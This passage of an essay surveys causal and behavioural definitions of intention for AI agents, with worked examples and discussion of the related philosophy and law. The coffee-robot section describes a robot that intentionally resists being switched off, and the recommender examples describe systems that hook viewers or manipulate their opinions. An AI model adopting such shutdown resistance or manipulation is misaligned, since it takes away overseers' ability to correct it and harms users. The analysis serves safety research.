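The new definition can also miss real reasons when the chosen policy carries a penalty. Suppose that nobody falls asleep and the recommender can't observe preferences. Half of viewers prefer comedy, 45 per cent prefer drama and 5 per cent prefer documentaries. Addictive content keeps all of them watching but carries a penalty of 0.1, so it is worth 0.9. Always showing comedy is worth 0.5, and guaranteeing that drama fans watch raises this to 0.95, which is more than 0.9. The definition therefore leaves out the documentary fans, and it does the same if we compare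 addictive content with always showing drama or always showing documentaries. Yet the recommender benefits from their watching just as it does from the others watching. Condition 3 removes side effects by discarding whatever isn't needed to change the choice, which also discards small benefits.

### Intention and causation

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. In outline, suppose the alternative policy would have produced the same outcome in context e. Then guaranteeing the outcome there would make no difference, and we could drop e from the set of contexts, which condition 3 forbids. So the outcome must have been different under the alternative, and the decision passes the but-for test.

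They conclude that an agent can't intentionally cause an outcome that would be the same under every policy. This is true of the sleeping viewer, but it isn't true in general, because the proof overlooks cases in which we have to fix several variables at once. One is Frankfurt's example, in the version where Jones is certain that Black would otherwise have persuaded him to shoot Smith. Suppose that Smith's death is worth 10 to Jones, poisoning costs him 1 and shooting would cost him 5. Poisoning is then worth 9. Not poisoning is worth

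- 5 if we guarantee nothing, since Jones ends up shooting Smith;
- 5 if we guarantee Smith's death;
- 0 if we guarantee that Black does nothing, since Smith then lives;
- 10 if we guarantee both.

Only the last is at least as good as poisoning, so Smith's death belongs to the smallest set and Jones intentionally causes it, even though Smith would have died whatever Jones did. The theorem about actual causation still holds, because the modified HP definition lets us hold Black's inaction fixed, and Smith then lives if Jones doesn't poison him. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* repeats the claim that nobody can intentionally cause what he can't influence, but this case is a counterexample.

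### What the diagram can rule out

We can draw a causal influence model as a diagram in which each variable has an arrow from every variable in its equation. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path of arrows leads from the decision to that outcome and on to the agent's utility. If no path leads from the decision to the outcome, the agent's choice can't affect the outcome. If no path leads from the outcome to utility, guaranteeing the outcome can't make any alternative more attractive. In Bob's case, a path leads from the fire through the insurance money to his utility, but no path leads from Alice's car to his utility.

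They also prove a converse, that for any diagram with such a path, there are some equations and probabilities under which an agent would intentionally cause the outcome. A diagram can therefore rule out an intention, but a path shows only that the intention is possible.

This is useful to a designer who knows how the parts of a system are connected but not how strongly. Everitt and colleagues consider a recommender whose posts influence a user's opinions, which influence what the user clicks on. The recommender might show polarising posts to make the user's clicks easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The posts still influence the user's opinions, but no path leads from those opinions to the reward.

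Ward and colleagues' theorem implies that the redesigned recommender can't intentionally change the user's opinions, although it may still change them as a side effect. This holds only if the diagram is right. Everitt and colleagues warn that the prediction mustn't include the effects of earlier posts, since that would restore the path. And because the theorem is about the agent's own model, it doesn't rule out the intention if that model contains a path missing from the designer's diagram.

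### The coffee robot

A goal is instrumental if an agent pursues it as a means to something else. AI safety researchers worry about such goals because a system may have harmful means of achieving a harmless purpose. Ward and colleagues describe a robot designed to fetch coffee. It has to get the beans, operate the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee is ready. The robot intentionally causes each of these steps, because it could skip any step that was going to happen anyway.

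As a numerical example of the last step, suppose that coffee is worth 10 to the robot, that there is a 0.1 chance that someone will try to switch it off, and that resisting lowers its utility by 2. Resisting when necessary has an expected utility of 10 − 0.1 × 2 = 9.8. Never resisting has an expected utility of 9, because the robot fails to fetch the coffee if it is switched off. If we guarantee that the robot stays on in the contexts where someone tries to switch it off, never resisting is worth 10, which is more than 9.8. The robot therefore intentionally stays on in those contexts, though its utility function gives no value to staying on. In the other contexts it would have stayed on anyway, so it has no such intention.

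### Incentives and intentions

Everitt and colleagues had already formalised instrumental goals as instrumental control incentives. To test for one on a variable, we leave the agent's decision unchanged but give the variable the value a different decision would have given it. The incentive exists if, given what the agent has observed, some such change would alter the agent's expected utility under every optimal policy.

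A diagram permits such an incentive under the same condition as an intention: there must be a path from the decision through the variable to utility. But an incentive belongs to the task, and an intention belongs to an agent that has chosen a particular policy. To see the difference, return to the recommender that observes preferences, and let A be 1 if the viewer gets hooked:

A = 1 if D = addictive; otherwise A = 0

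H = 1 if A = 1 or D = X; otherwise H = 0

For a drama fan, showing drama and showing addictive content are both optimal. If the recommender shows addictive content, changing A to 0 would lose the viewer. If it shows drama, changing A to 1 would make no difference, because the viewer is already watching. An instrumental control incentive to hook the viewer requires the change to matter under every optimal policy, so there is none here.

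A recommender that always shows addictive content intends to hook drama fans. The alternative is always showing comedy, which drama fans would watch only if they were hooked, and guaranteeing that they are hooked (A = 1) would make that alternative worth 1. So a designer who finds no incentive to hook viewers can conclude only that the system could do equally well without hooking them.

There can also be an incentive without an intention. Under any optimal policy, H for a comedy fan would fall to 0 if it were set to the value it would have if the recommender showed drama, so there is an instrumental control incentive on whether comedy fans watch. But as we saw, the recommender doesn't intentionally cause them to watch when the alternative is always showing comedy.

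The variable A also distinguishes the manipulative recommender from the helpful one. A recommender that matched preferences would still intentionally cause drama fans to watch, relative to always showing comedy, but it wouldn't hook anyone. In a model without A, the two systems have the same intentions about watching.

### What the definition assumes

Ward and colleagues allow the agent only one decision, but that decision can be the choice of a policy for a long series of moves. The coffee robot, for example, decides in advance what it will do if someone reaches for the switch. The definition doesn't cover an agent that makes several separate decisions, which Ward and colleagues leave to later work.

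The definition also assumes that the agent chooses an optimal policy. Suppose a badly trained recommender always shows drama, which is worth 0.5. Matching preferences would be worth 1, so condition 2 holds before we guarantee anything, and the recommender intends nothing relative to that alternative. Always showing comedy would also be worth 0.5, so the recommender intends nothing relative to that either. We might still want to say that it shows drama to get people to watch. Under the definition, an agent's choice is evidence of its reasons only when the choice was better than the alternative, so the definition is of little use when the agent has made a mistake.

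Finally, to apply the definition we have to know the agent's utility function and its model of the world. An engineer who wrote the recommender's objective may know the utility function, though a trained system doesn't necessarily pursue the objective its engineers gave it. Few people could write down either for a large language model, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition that requires neither.

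## Inferring a system's intentions from its behaviour

Alice would stop watering her plants if she knew that they would grow anyway. We can tell from this that she intends them to grow, without knowing how much she values them. Ward and colleagues use the same idea to test systems whose beliefs and utilities nobody can write down. They guarantee an outcome and see whether the system's behaviour changes.

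### The behavioural definition

They represent a system as a policy oracle, a function that takes any intervention on a causal model and gives the policy the system would follow after it. The model doesn't need utility variables, and it represents the world as it is, not as the system believes it to be. Suppose the system follows policy π when nobody intervenes. As in the subjective definition, we look for a set of variables, with a set of contexts for each, that is just large enough to change the choice when we fix those variables, in those contexts, at the values they have under π. The subjective definition tests for a change by comparing expected utilities. Under the behavioural definition, the system must actually stop following π. If it does, it behaviourally intends to cause those values in those contexts. Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree if

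- the system is robustly optimal, meaning that after any intervention it follows a policy that maximises its expected utility, and
- it follows π instead of an alternative only when π is strictly better.

To prove this, first suppose the guarantee makes the system switch from π to π′. Fixing outcomes that π would have produced anyway doesn't change the value of π, so a robustly optimal system would switch only if π′ had become at least as good, which is what the subjective definition requires. Conversely, suppose the guarantee makes π′ at least as good as π. A robustly optimal system must then give up π if π′ is better, and by the second assumption it also gives up π if they are equally good.

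The proof also assumes that the system understands the world correctly and knows about the guarantee, because it uses one model for both the world and the system's beliefs. The theorem doesn't state either assumption. If nobody tells Alice about the new sprinkler, for example, she will go on watering.

The other unstated assumption is that the reference set contains whatever policy the system would switch to. This matters for Daniel, the philanthropist. While both programmes are open to him, he switches only if the schools are guaranteed, so, judged by his behaviour, he intends to support the schools but not the clinics. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner wanted to avoid that answer, and an experimenter could do so by withdrawing the second programme, since choosing the reference set in an experiment means choosing which options to leave open.

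The definition also covers very simple systems. A thermostat that turns off the heating when the room will be warm anyway behaviourally intends to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept this, but they consider talk of intention more appropriate the better we can model a system as a rational agent.

### CoinRun and GPT-4

Ward and colleagues first apply the definition to experiments that other researchers had run with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. The coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. An agent trained only on such levels kept running to the end even when the researchers put the coin directly in front of it. An agent trained with coins in many places went to the coin wherever it was, and stopped heading for the end when the coin was directly in front of it. Ward and colleagues conclude that the second agent intended to get the coin and the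 first did not.

The evidence about the first agent is weaker than this suggests. An outcome can be one of several reasons that matter only in combination, and the paper concedes that checking every combination is infeasible. The experiment therefore shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own. For the second agent, the definition depends on what it would do if it were going to get the coin anyway, and putting a coin in front of it makes the coin easy to get but doesn't quite guarantee it. The agent's change of route is still good evidence that it was pursuing the coin.

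They also tested GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. They gave it a scenario, added a sentence that guaranteed some outcome, and counted any change in the meaning of its reply as a change of policy.

In one scenario, a user who may be having a heart attack asks whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 tells the user to call emergency services and not to self-treat. When the user adds that an ambulance is already on its way, GPT-4 recommends the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to make the user seek medical help.

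In another, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already suggested a banana, it agreed, but if the user had suggested an apple, it went on hinting. This is the most convincing of the demonstrations, because the apple case shows that GPT-4 wasn't reacting to just any mention of fruit, and because they had set the goal themselves and so could check the test against a known answer.

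They then told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and had it write out its reasoning. GPT-4 noted that it needed "monkey" first. It asked the user to guess a fruit that monkeys like and, once the user had said "monkey", tried to get the user to name the fruit. They conclude that GPT-4 intended the user to say "monkey" as a means to an end. That is plausible, but this time they did not guarantee any outcome, and the user said "monkey" because GPT-4 prompted it. A test closer to the definition would have the user say "monkey" at the start.

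These early demonstrations used a model that has long since been surpassed, and they show only one conversation for each version of a scenario. Small changes in wording can also strongly affect a language model's responses. The theorem applies to GPT-4 only if it is close to robustly optimal. Ward and colleagues argue that it is, because it adapts to a wide range of tasks and prompts, but they say in their conclusion that it is unclear how far this is true of language models.

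### When a prompt changes more than the outcome

One of their own examples shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translates a text containing dangerous instructions when a user asks it to, but refuses when the user adds that he already knows how to do what the text describes. Its behaviour changed when the user's knowledge was guaranteed, so a naive application of the definition implies that it had intended him to acquire that knowledge.

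Ward and colleagues offer two readings. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was until the user named the subject. In that case, the remark changed its beliefs about the request, and it hadn't intended to teach the user anything dangerous. Alternatively, it may have understood the text from the start and translated it to be helpful, until the remark made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Ward and colleagues allow that it may then have intended to instruct the user.

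Even on the second reading, though, the refusal isn't evidence of that intention. The remark changed GPT-4's priorities, which could have led it to refuse whether or not it had intended the user to learn anything. The test needs a control like the apple, such as a remark that mentions the subject of the text without claiming that the user already knows about it. If GPT-4 still refuses, the user's knowledge doesn't explain the refusal.

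The same doubt applies to the ambulance dialogue. The added sentence suggests that someone took the symptoms seriously enough to send help, and that alone might make advice about aspirin seem more appropriate. We could check this by telling GPT-4 that the user has called an ambulance but none is available.

It is also hard to decide whether two replies express the same policy. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) study a related problem in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, though they don't test for intention. They want to infer what a language model would have done in a different situation, given what it did in the actual one. Earlier methods worked on tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model produces one at a time, and always made the token that the model actually produced more likely in the new situation.

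The token-level method can reverse the meaning of an action. In an example from Pona and colleagues, an agent in a text adventure meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. Had it met a lion instead, option 2 would have been to face the lion. The token-level method makes option 2 more likely with the lion, although the agent has just shown caution. Pona and colleagues first classify each action by its meaning, here as cautious or courageous, then infer which class the agent would have chosen and work back to the actions in that class.

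On three datasets, this method kept the meaning of the actual and inferred behaviour more consistent than the token-level method did. But a person or another language model has to choose the classes. If the classes are too broad, the behavioural test will miss real changes of policy, and if they are too narrow, it will count a change of wording as a change of policy.

### How hard was it trying?

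Investigators can't replay a fatal car accident with the collision guaranteed as easily as we can edit a prompt and ask again, but they may still have the software that was driving the car. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) compares what such software did with the most and the least it could have done to bring about the collision.

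They model the situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available to the agent, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. For any state, a program can calculate the highest and lowest probabilities of a collision under any reasonable policy, Pmax and Pmin, and its probability under the car's actual policy, P. Then

scope of agency = Pmax − Pmin

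intention quotient = (P − Pmin) / (Pmax − Pmin)

The scope of agency measures how much difference the agent could make. The quotient is 1 if the agent did as much as possible to bring about the event and 0 if it did as much as possible to avoid it. For a sequence of states, the scope of agency is the average across the states, and the quotient is an average that gives more weight to states where the agent had more influence.

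Suppose, with invented figures, that a car approaches a pedestrian on a dry road and then reaches ice.

| | Pmax | Pmin | P | Scope of agency | Intention quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry road | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| ice | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The average scope of agency is 0.45. The weighted quotient is (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.1)/0.9, or about 0.68. The car's behaviour on the ice gets little weight because it made little difference.

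If the scope of agency is at least 0.5, Cano Córdoba and colleagues treat a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intentional behaviour and a quotient of at most 0.25 as evidence of non-intentional behaviour. In all other cases, including this car's, the evidence is insufficient, and they generate similar scenarios to get more.

In their case study, a simulated car hits a pedestrian on a slippery road where a parked truck blocks the view. The car's quotient was 0.73, but its scope of agency was only 0.18. They kept the movements that led to the collision and varied the slipperiness of the road, the pedestrian's caution and whether the truck was there. Across the original and 20 such scenarios, the quotient averaged 0.84 and the scope of agency 0.50, just enough to conclude that the behaviour was intentional. Of two other driving policies, one scored 0.14, which is evidence of non-intentional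 behaviour, and the other scored 0.53, which was still inconclusive after 100 scenarios.

*Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba's later thesis, calls these thresholds "reasonable arbitrary choices" and recommends adjusting them to the standard of proof required. An upper threshold of 0.85 would have left the first car's case undecided too. With the added scenarios, the finding is mostly about how the car's policy drives in similar situations, because its scope of agency on the actual road is still 0.18.

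Unlike Ward and colleagues' subjective definition, this method allows for an agent that pursues a goal imperfectly. *Towards Responsible AI* gives three reasons why an agent might do so: its training ended too early, it was balancing several goals, or it learned in an environment slightly different from the real one. The thesis also defines an agent as committed to a goal if, from some point on, its quotient stays high whenever the goal is neither nearly impossible nor nearly certain.

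The method's main weakness is that it ignores the agent's beliefs and utilities. A random policy might get a high quotient by chance. A car that can't detect pedestrians and accelerates only to arrive sooner might also get one, if accelerating is the surest way to hit someone. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that without knowing the agent's beliefs they can claim only incomplete evidence of intention.

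### Intentions as interventions

Sometimes we don't know whether an agent was involved. *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions* (Compagno and Zennaro, 2026) gives the example of a house where the weather and the heater both affect the room temperature, but the weather doesn't affect the heater. If records show that the heater tends to be on in cold weather, someone may be operating it.

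They argue against adding the person's intention to the model as another variable. If it is a background variable, the model can reproduce how often the heater is on, but can't explain why it is on in cold weather. If it is an ordinary variable that depends on the temperature and controls the heater, the model contains a loop, because the heater affects the temperature. Using separate variables for earlier and later times would break the loop, but would require repeated measurements. They also object that an intention variable makes the person just another mechanism, so the model no longer shows how the house would behave without anyone in it.

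They extend these criticisms to Ward and colleagues' models, but the objection about loops doesn't apply there. A structural causal influence model has no arrow from an outcome back to the decision, because the agent chooses its policy by anticipating the outcome.

Compagno and Zennaro instead propose an intentional intervention, which sets a variable by a rule that depends on what would happen if the agent did nothing, rather than to a fixed value as an ordinary intervention does. They represent this with a structural final model, which contains two copies of the causal model with the same background variables. The first copy represents what would have happened without the agent, and the second what actually happened. An arrow runs from the outcome in the first copy to the agent's action in the second, so there is no loop.

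In the simulation, the weather is cold (0) or warm (1), and the heater would be off (0) or on (1) at random if left alone. The temperature is the sum of the weather and heater values, plus negligible noise. The agent turns the heater on if the temperature would otherwise be below 0.5, and off if not.

| Weather | Heater without agent | Temperature without agent | Heater with agent | Temperature with agent |
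|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The four cases are equally likely. Without the agent, the heater is on half the time whatever the weather. With the agent, it is on half the time in cold weather and never in warm weather, so its dependence on the weather shows that the agent is present.

The second row shows a flaw in the example. The room would have been warm because the heater was on, so the agent turns the heater off and the room gets cold. To leave a working heater alone, the agent would need a rule that depends on both the heater's state and the temperature, but the definition allows only one variable. Compagno and Zennaro leave rules with several variables to later work.

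The method detects an agent only if the original causal model is right. A sensor that turns on the heater in cold weather would leave the same pattern in the records as an agent. The method can also miss an agent, since someone who always sets the heater as it would have been anyway leaves no trace.

An agent's aim can be inferred by intervening on its possible aims and checking whether its behaviour changes. In one simulation, smoking causes both pleasure and lung damage. Removing the damage left the rate of smoking unchanged, but removing the pleasure changed it, so the inferred aim is pleasure. The method doesn't assume that the agent is rational, only that it knows the causal structure and that background conditions stay stable while it acts.

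However, an agent can respond to an outcome without aiming at it. Suppose a man smokes unless his lungs would be badly damaged. If we set the damage to a severe level, he stops, so by this method damage is one of his aims. Ward and colleagues' test gives a better result if he smokes for pleasure and dislikes the moderate damage smoking does. If he were going to suffer that damage anyway, he would have even less reason to stop, so by their test he doesn't intend it.

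### What each method needs

| Method | What the observer needs | When it gives a false positive |
|---|---|---|
| Ward and colleagues' behavioural test | a way to guarantee the outcome, let the system know, and observe it again | the guarantee also changes the system's goals or its other beliefs |
| Cano Córdoba and colleagues' quotient | an accurate model of the environment and the system's policy | the event is a side effect, or the system acts by chance or in ignorance |
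| Compagno and Zennaro's agent detection | the correct causal diagram and records of what happened | the diagram omits a causal link |
| Compagno and Zennaro's search for aims | the causal model and a way to set each possible aim | the system responds to an outcome it isn't seeking |

Investigators could combine the first two methods. If a car's quotient for collisions is high, they could put its software in a simulator, make a collision inevitable, and give the software that information in a form it can use. A car that was accelerating only to arrive sooner would still accelerate. If it was accelerating to hit the pedestrian, and speed has some disadvantage for it, it would no longer have a reason to accelerate.

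## Means, side effects and foreseen harm in philosophy and law

A car that accelerates only to arrive sooner doesn't intend to hit a pedestrian, even if its software predicts the collision. Philosophers have long disagreed about how much intending a harm differs morally from merely foreseeing it, and criminal courts often treat the two alike.

### The intention with which someone acts

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished three uses of the word. A student may intend to sit an exam next summer, trip someone intentionally, or open a window with the intention of cooling the room. The causal definitions model only the third, the intention with which someone acts, as Ward and colleagues state.

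Anscombe identified what a person intends by asking "Why?" In her example, a man pumps poisoned water into a house's supply to kill the people inside. He moves his arm to work the pump, works the pump to fill the tank, and fills the tank to poison the household. The pump also clicks, but making it click is not one of his reasons for pumping. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test also classes filling the tank as intended and the clicking as unintended. If the tank were going to fill with poisoned water anyway, he would have no reason to pump, but he would still pump if the clicking were going to happen anyway.

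Anscombe denied that intentions are causes of actions. Compagno and Zennaro cite her when they object to treating an intention as a causal variable. They instead represent an intention as a relation between two models.

Donald Davidson took the opposite view in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). He held that a reason consists of a favourable attitude, such as a desire, and a belief that the act will serve it, and that someone acts for that reason only if it causes the action. Utilities and probabilities are rough counterparts of Davidson's attitudes and beliefs, but the causal definitions don't require them to have caused anything.

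Suppose a woman visits her rich aunt. The aunt's pleasure is worth 10 to her, a better chance of an inheritance is also worth 10, and the visit itself is worth −1, so visiting is worth 19 in total. Staying at home would be worth 10 if she were guaranteed one benefit anyway and 20 if she were guaranteed both, so in the model she intends both. Davidson would allow that she might want the money, know that the visit will help, and still go only out of affection. An agent that maximises utility acts on everything it values, so the model can't represent a reason that she had but didn't act on. We could set the value of the money to 0 for this decision, but that would assume she didn't act for the money, which is what the model is supposed to determine.

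### Plans and commitments

Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) starts from intentions for the future and gives them three roles. They set problems for further planning, rule out incompatible plans, and guide the agent's efforts until he succeeds. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* illustrates his view with someone in London who intends to fly to Los Angeles tomorrow. He has to work out how to get to the airport. He can't also intend to fly to Shenzhen tomorrow, though he may want to do both. If the airline cancels his flight, he will look for another.

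An intention can also settle a choice between options of equal utility. If two flights are equally good and the traveller picks the earlier one, he has a reason to set his alarm. His utilities for the flights are the same before and after he decides, so a definition of intention based on them can't reflect his decision.

*Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) expressed Bratman's theory in a formal logic. Roughly, an agent has a persistent goal if it believes that something isn't yet true, wants it to become true, and will keep this goal until it believes that the goal is achieved, impossible or no longer supported by the reason for adopting it. An intention is a persistent goal to act in a certain way. Under this definition, an agent can expect a side effect without intending it. For example, a patient who expects a filling to hurt isn't committed to feeling pain,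 so he won't ask the dentist to try again if it's painless.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention for one act at one time, so they leave all this out. Ward and colleagues claim to capture commitment because their agent chooses a policy, which fixes its later decisions. Defining intention over policies works well for conditional intentions. In *Holloway v. United States*, a carjacker argued that he did not intend to kill because he would have killed the driver only if the driver had refused to give up the keys. The US Supreme Court rejected this defence. In Ward and colleagues' terms, the carjacker's policy included killing in the contexts where the driver refused.

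But choosing a policy captures only part of what commitment involves. Bratman's traveller could reconsider his trip and has some reason not to keep doing so, whereas an agent that has chosen a policy has no further decisions to make. Ward and colleagues object that logical frameworks, for their part, usually take intention as primitive and don't combine easily with statistical learning. According to *Towards Responsible AI*, a well-known textbook on multi-agent systems calls trying to define intention formally "the road to hell".

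### Two bombers

The doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, permits an act with both good and bad effects if it meets four conditions. The act must not be wrong in itself, the agent must intend only the good effect, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and the good must be important enough to justify the bad.

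The standard example compares two bombers. The terror bomber kills civilians to frighten the enemy into surrendering. The strategic bomber destroys a munitions factory, knowing that the explosion will kill the same number of civilians next door. Suppose that victory is worth 100 to each bomber, the deaths −10 and the flight −1, so bombing is worth 89. If the civilians were going to die anyway, staying on the ground would be worth 90 to the terror bomber, because the enemy would surrender, but −10 to the strategic bomber, because the factory would still be standing. So only the terror bomber intends the deaths, although both bombers raised the probability of the deaths by the same amount.

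Bratman reached the same verdict by appealing to the three roles of intention. Unlike the strategic bomber, the terror bomber has to work out how to kill the civilians, would reject a troop movement that might prompt the enemy to evacuate them, and would have a reason to try again if they survived.

These tests can establish what each man intends, but not whether that intention matters morally. Judith Jarvis Thomson objected that a pilot who wonders whether he may drop his bombs should consider what they will do, not his own motives. Thomas Nagel defended the distinction between intended and foreseen harm with an argument close to Bratman's test. He argued that someone who aims at a harm is guided by it, because he must adjust his actions to make sure it happens.

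### Does the terror bomber need anyone to die?

Jonathan Bennett challenged the contrast between the bombers in lectures he gave in 1980. We can set out his argument in steps:

1. A person intends only his ends and the means he needs to achieve them.
2. The terror bomber's end is to make the enemy surrender.
3. For that, he needs the civilians to seem dead until the war is over.
4. He doesn't need them to be dead. If they all got up unharmed after the surrender, his plan would have worked just as well.
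5. So he doesn't intend their deaths.

The fact that the terror bomber can't make the civilians seem dead without killing them doesn't show that he intends their deaths. The strategic bomber can't destroy the factory without killing civilians either, and he is supposed not to intend their deaths.

Another reply rejects the first step. Philippa Foot imagined cavers who escape by dynamiting a fat man stuck in the cave's mouth. They can hardly claim that they intended only to blow him to pieces, because that is too close to killing him. Philosophers call this the closeness problem, but they have not agreed on how to measure closeness. Being blown to pieces is not logically equivalent to dying, and *Hyperintensional Intention* argues that someone can intend one thing without intending another even when the two are logically equivalent.

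In a causal model, we must specify how the deaths relate to the surrender. There are at least two ways to model the terror bombing. In one, the bombs kill the civilians, and their deaths make them seem dead. In the other, the bombs cause injuries, which both kill the civilians and make them seem dead. The table shows what not bombing would be worth.

| Settled in advance | They seem dead because they are dead | Injuries cause both |
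|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 |
| the injuries | not in the model | 90 |
| the deaths | 90 | −10 |
| their seeming dead | 100 | 100 |

Bombing is worth 89, so in the first model the bomber intends the deaths even though he doesn't need them. This is a reasonable answer to Bennett, since the bomber actually makes people seem dead by killing them, whether or not something else would have worked. In the second model, he intends the injuries but not the deaths. Bennett can insist on the second model, and the definition provides no reason to reject it, just as it doesn't determine whether to include the collision in the loop version of the trolley problem. For the loop case, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner advised leaving out a distinction that the agent can't imagine, but a bomber who knows Bennett's argument can imagine the distinction between the injuries and the deaths.

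Warren Quinn (1989) replied by revising the doctrine. In his version, what matters is whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something that serves his purpose precisely because they are involved, and harms them as a result. He need not intend the harm itself. The terror bomber needs the civilians to be caught in the explosion, however we describe its effect on them, while the strategic bomber's plan would work just as well if the buildings next door were empty.

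We can add Quinn's test to a causal model by asking whether the agent intends anything that happens to the victims and harms them. The terror bomber does in both models, and the strategic bomber doesn't. This removes the dispute about injuries and deaths, but the modeller can still choose which variables to include. If the enemy's leaders would surrender as soon as they saw the explosion and believed that civilians had died, a model could connect the bombs to that belief without including anything that happens to the civilians. Bennett's argument would then apply to Quinn's test as well.

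### Getting what you wanted by accident

In an example from Chisholm, a nephew on his way to murder his uncle accidentally runs him over. This is a problem for definitions of intention that require only that a desire cause a result. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) discusses one such definition, from the psychologists Quillien and German, under which an agent intended X if its attitude towards X caused X. The nephew wanted his uncle dead, this desire made him nervous, and his nervousness caused the fatal accident, so by this definition he intended his uncle's death.

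Definitions based on the agent's beliefs avoid this mistake. In Ward and colleagues' model of the nephew's beliefs, the pedestrian and the uncle are different people, so hitting the pedestrian does not help cause the uncle's death, which the nephew wants. The nephew also lost control of the car, so he arguably had no choice at that moment.

Philosophers call cases of this kind deviant causal chains, and others don't depend on a false belief about who the victim is. Davidson discusses one that he credits to Daniel Bennett. A man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man intended to kill his enemy and caused his death, but few of us would say he killed him intentionally.

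Suppose, with invented figures, that the shooter distinguishes three contexts: the bullet hits (probability 0.7), it misses and the pigs kill the victim (0.01), or the victim lives. The death is worth 10 to him and a bullet costs 1, so shooting is worth 6.1. If we guarantee the death only in the context where the bullet would have hit, not shooting is worth 7, which is more than shooting. Ward and colleagues' definition therefore says that he doesn't intentionally cause the death by pigs. But if a bullet costs only 0.05, shooting is worth 7.05, and we have to guarantee the death in the pig context too. The definition then says that he does intentionally cause the death by pigs, although the price of a bullet shouldn't affect whether he does.

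The definition fails here because it depends on the contexts in which the death gave him a reason to shoot, not on whether the death came about as he planned. According to *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Cohen and Levesque require the agent to have at least an initial plan, and they add a clause to exclude goals reached by accident. Such a clause could exclude the case of the pigs, but it must also allow small departures from the plan, as when a bullet aimed at the head hits the heart.

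### Hoping and intending

Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the lottery player and the surgeon intend to succeed, though we would say they only hope to. The obvious remedy is to require a minimum probability of success.

But a minimum probability of success would also excuse an assassin who fires from so far away that he will almost certainly miss. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* takes this case from Alexander and Kessler and holds that the assassin intends to kill, since otherwise people could attempt long shots with impunity. In a harmless example from Davidson, a man presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies but doubts that the tenth will be legible. If it is, he has made ten copies intentionally.

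The assassin can aim and the copier can press harder, but the lottery player has no influence over the draw once he has entered it. The surgeon can also influence his result, which suggests that when we say he hopes to cure the patient, we are expressing doubt about the result, not denying that he intends it. The causal definitions have no separate measure of skill or control that would distinguish the lottery player from the other three.

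Bratman described a case where even a skilled agent may not intend what he is trying to do. Someone plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. The games are linked so that he can't hit both targets, and he knows it. Bratman held that the player doesn't intend to hit either target, because it would be irrational to intend both and he has no more reason to intend one than the other.

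Suppose each target is worth 10 to the player, he has a 0.3 chance of hitting each, and playing costs 1. Playing is worth 5. Not playing would be worth 3 if one game still had the result it would have had with him playing, and 6 if both did. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition therefore implies that he intends to hit each target, although he knows that he can't hit both. Ward and colleagues' definition avoids this conflict because each intention applies only in the contexts where he hits that target.

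### Oblique intent

Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts infer intent, and sometimes impute it, to allocate blame and manage risk, so legal intent has never been simply a description of someone's state of mind. This is a reason to start from the law when defining intent for algorithms, as Hal Ashton does in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*.

Direct intent in law covers both ends and means. An English court found that a man who bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption had still intended to corrupt him. The causal definitions give the same result, because he would have had no reason to offer the bribe if the mayor were going to be corrupted anyway.

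Someone can foresee a side effect without wanting it. In an example from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, a man blows up a plane for the insurance. He has no wish to kill the passengers, but he knows that they will almost certainly die if his bomb explodes. Under *R v Woollin*, an English jury may find that he intended their deaths if death or serious harm was virtually certain and he knew it. This is called oblique intent. Similarly, under the American Model Penal Code, someone acts "knowingly" if he is aware that a result is practically certain. Ordinary speakers may take a similar view, since Joshua Knobe found that people readily call a foreseen harm intentional.

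By this standard, the strategic bomber also intends the civilians' deaths. The law can treat him differently from the terror bomber only on a ground other than intention, such as a justification for the bombing.

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* tries to separate direct from oblique intent, but one clause of its definition of direct intent makes the distinction hard to maintain. Under that clause, an agent directly intends a result if they foresaw it and could have done something less likely to cause it. The man with the bomb could have stayed at home, so he would directly intend the passengers' deaths, and few cases would be left that count only as oblique intent.

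Ashton's other paper avoids this by building on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. Suppose that an agent does a and directly intends O = o. He obliquely intends a different outcome, O* = o*, if either of these is true:

(a) Pr([A ← a](O* = o*)) > C

(b) Pr([A ← a](O* = o* and O = o)) / Pr([A ← a](O = o)) > C

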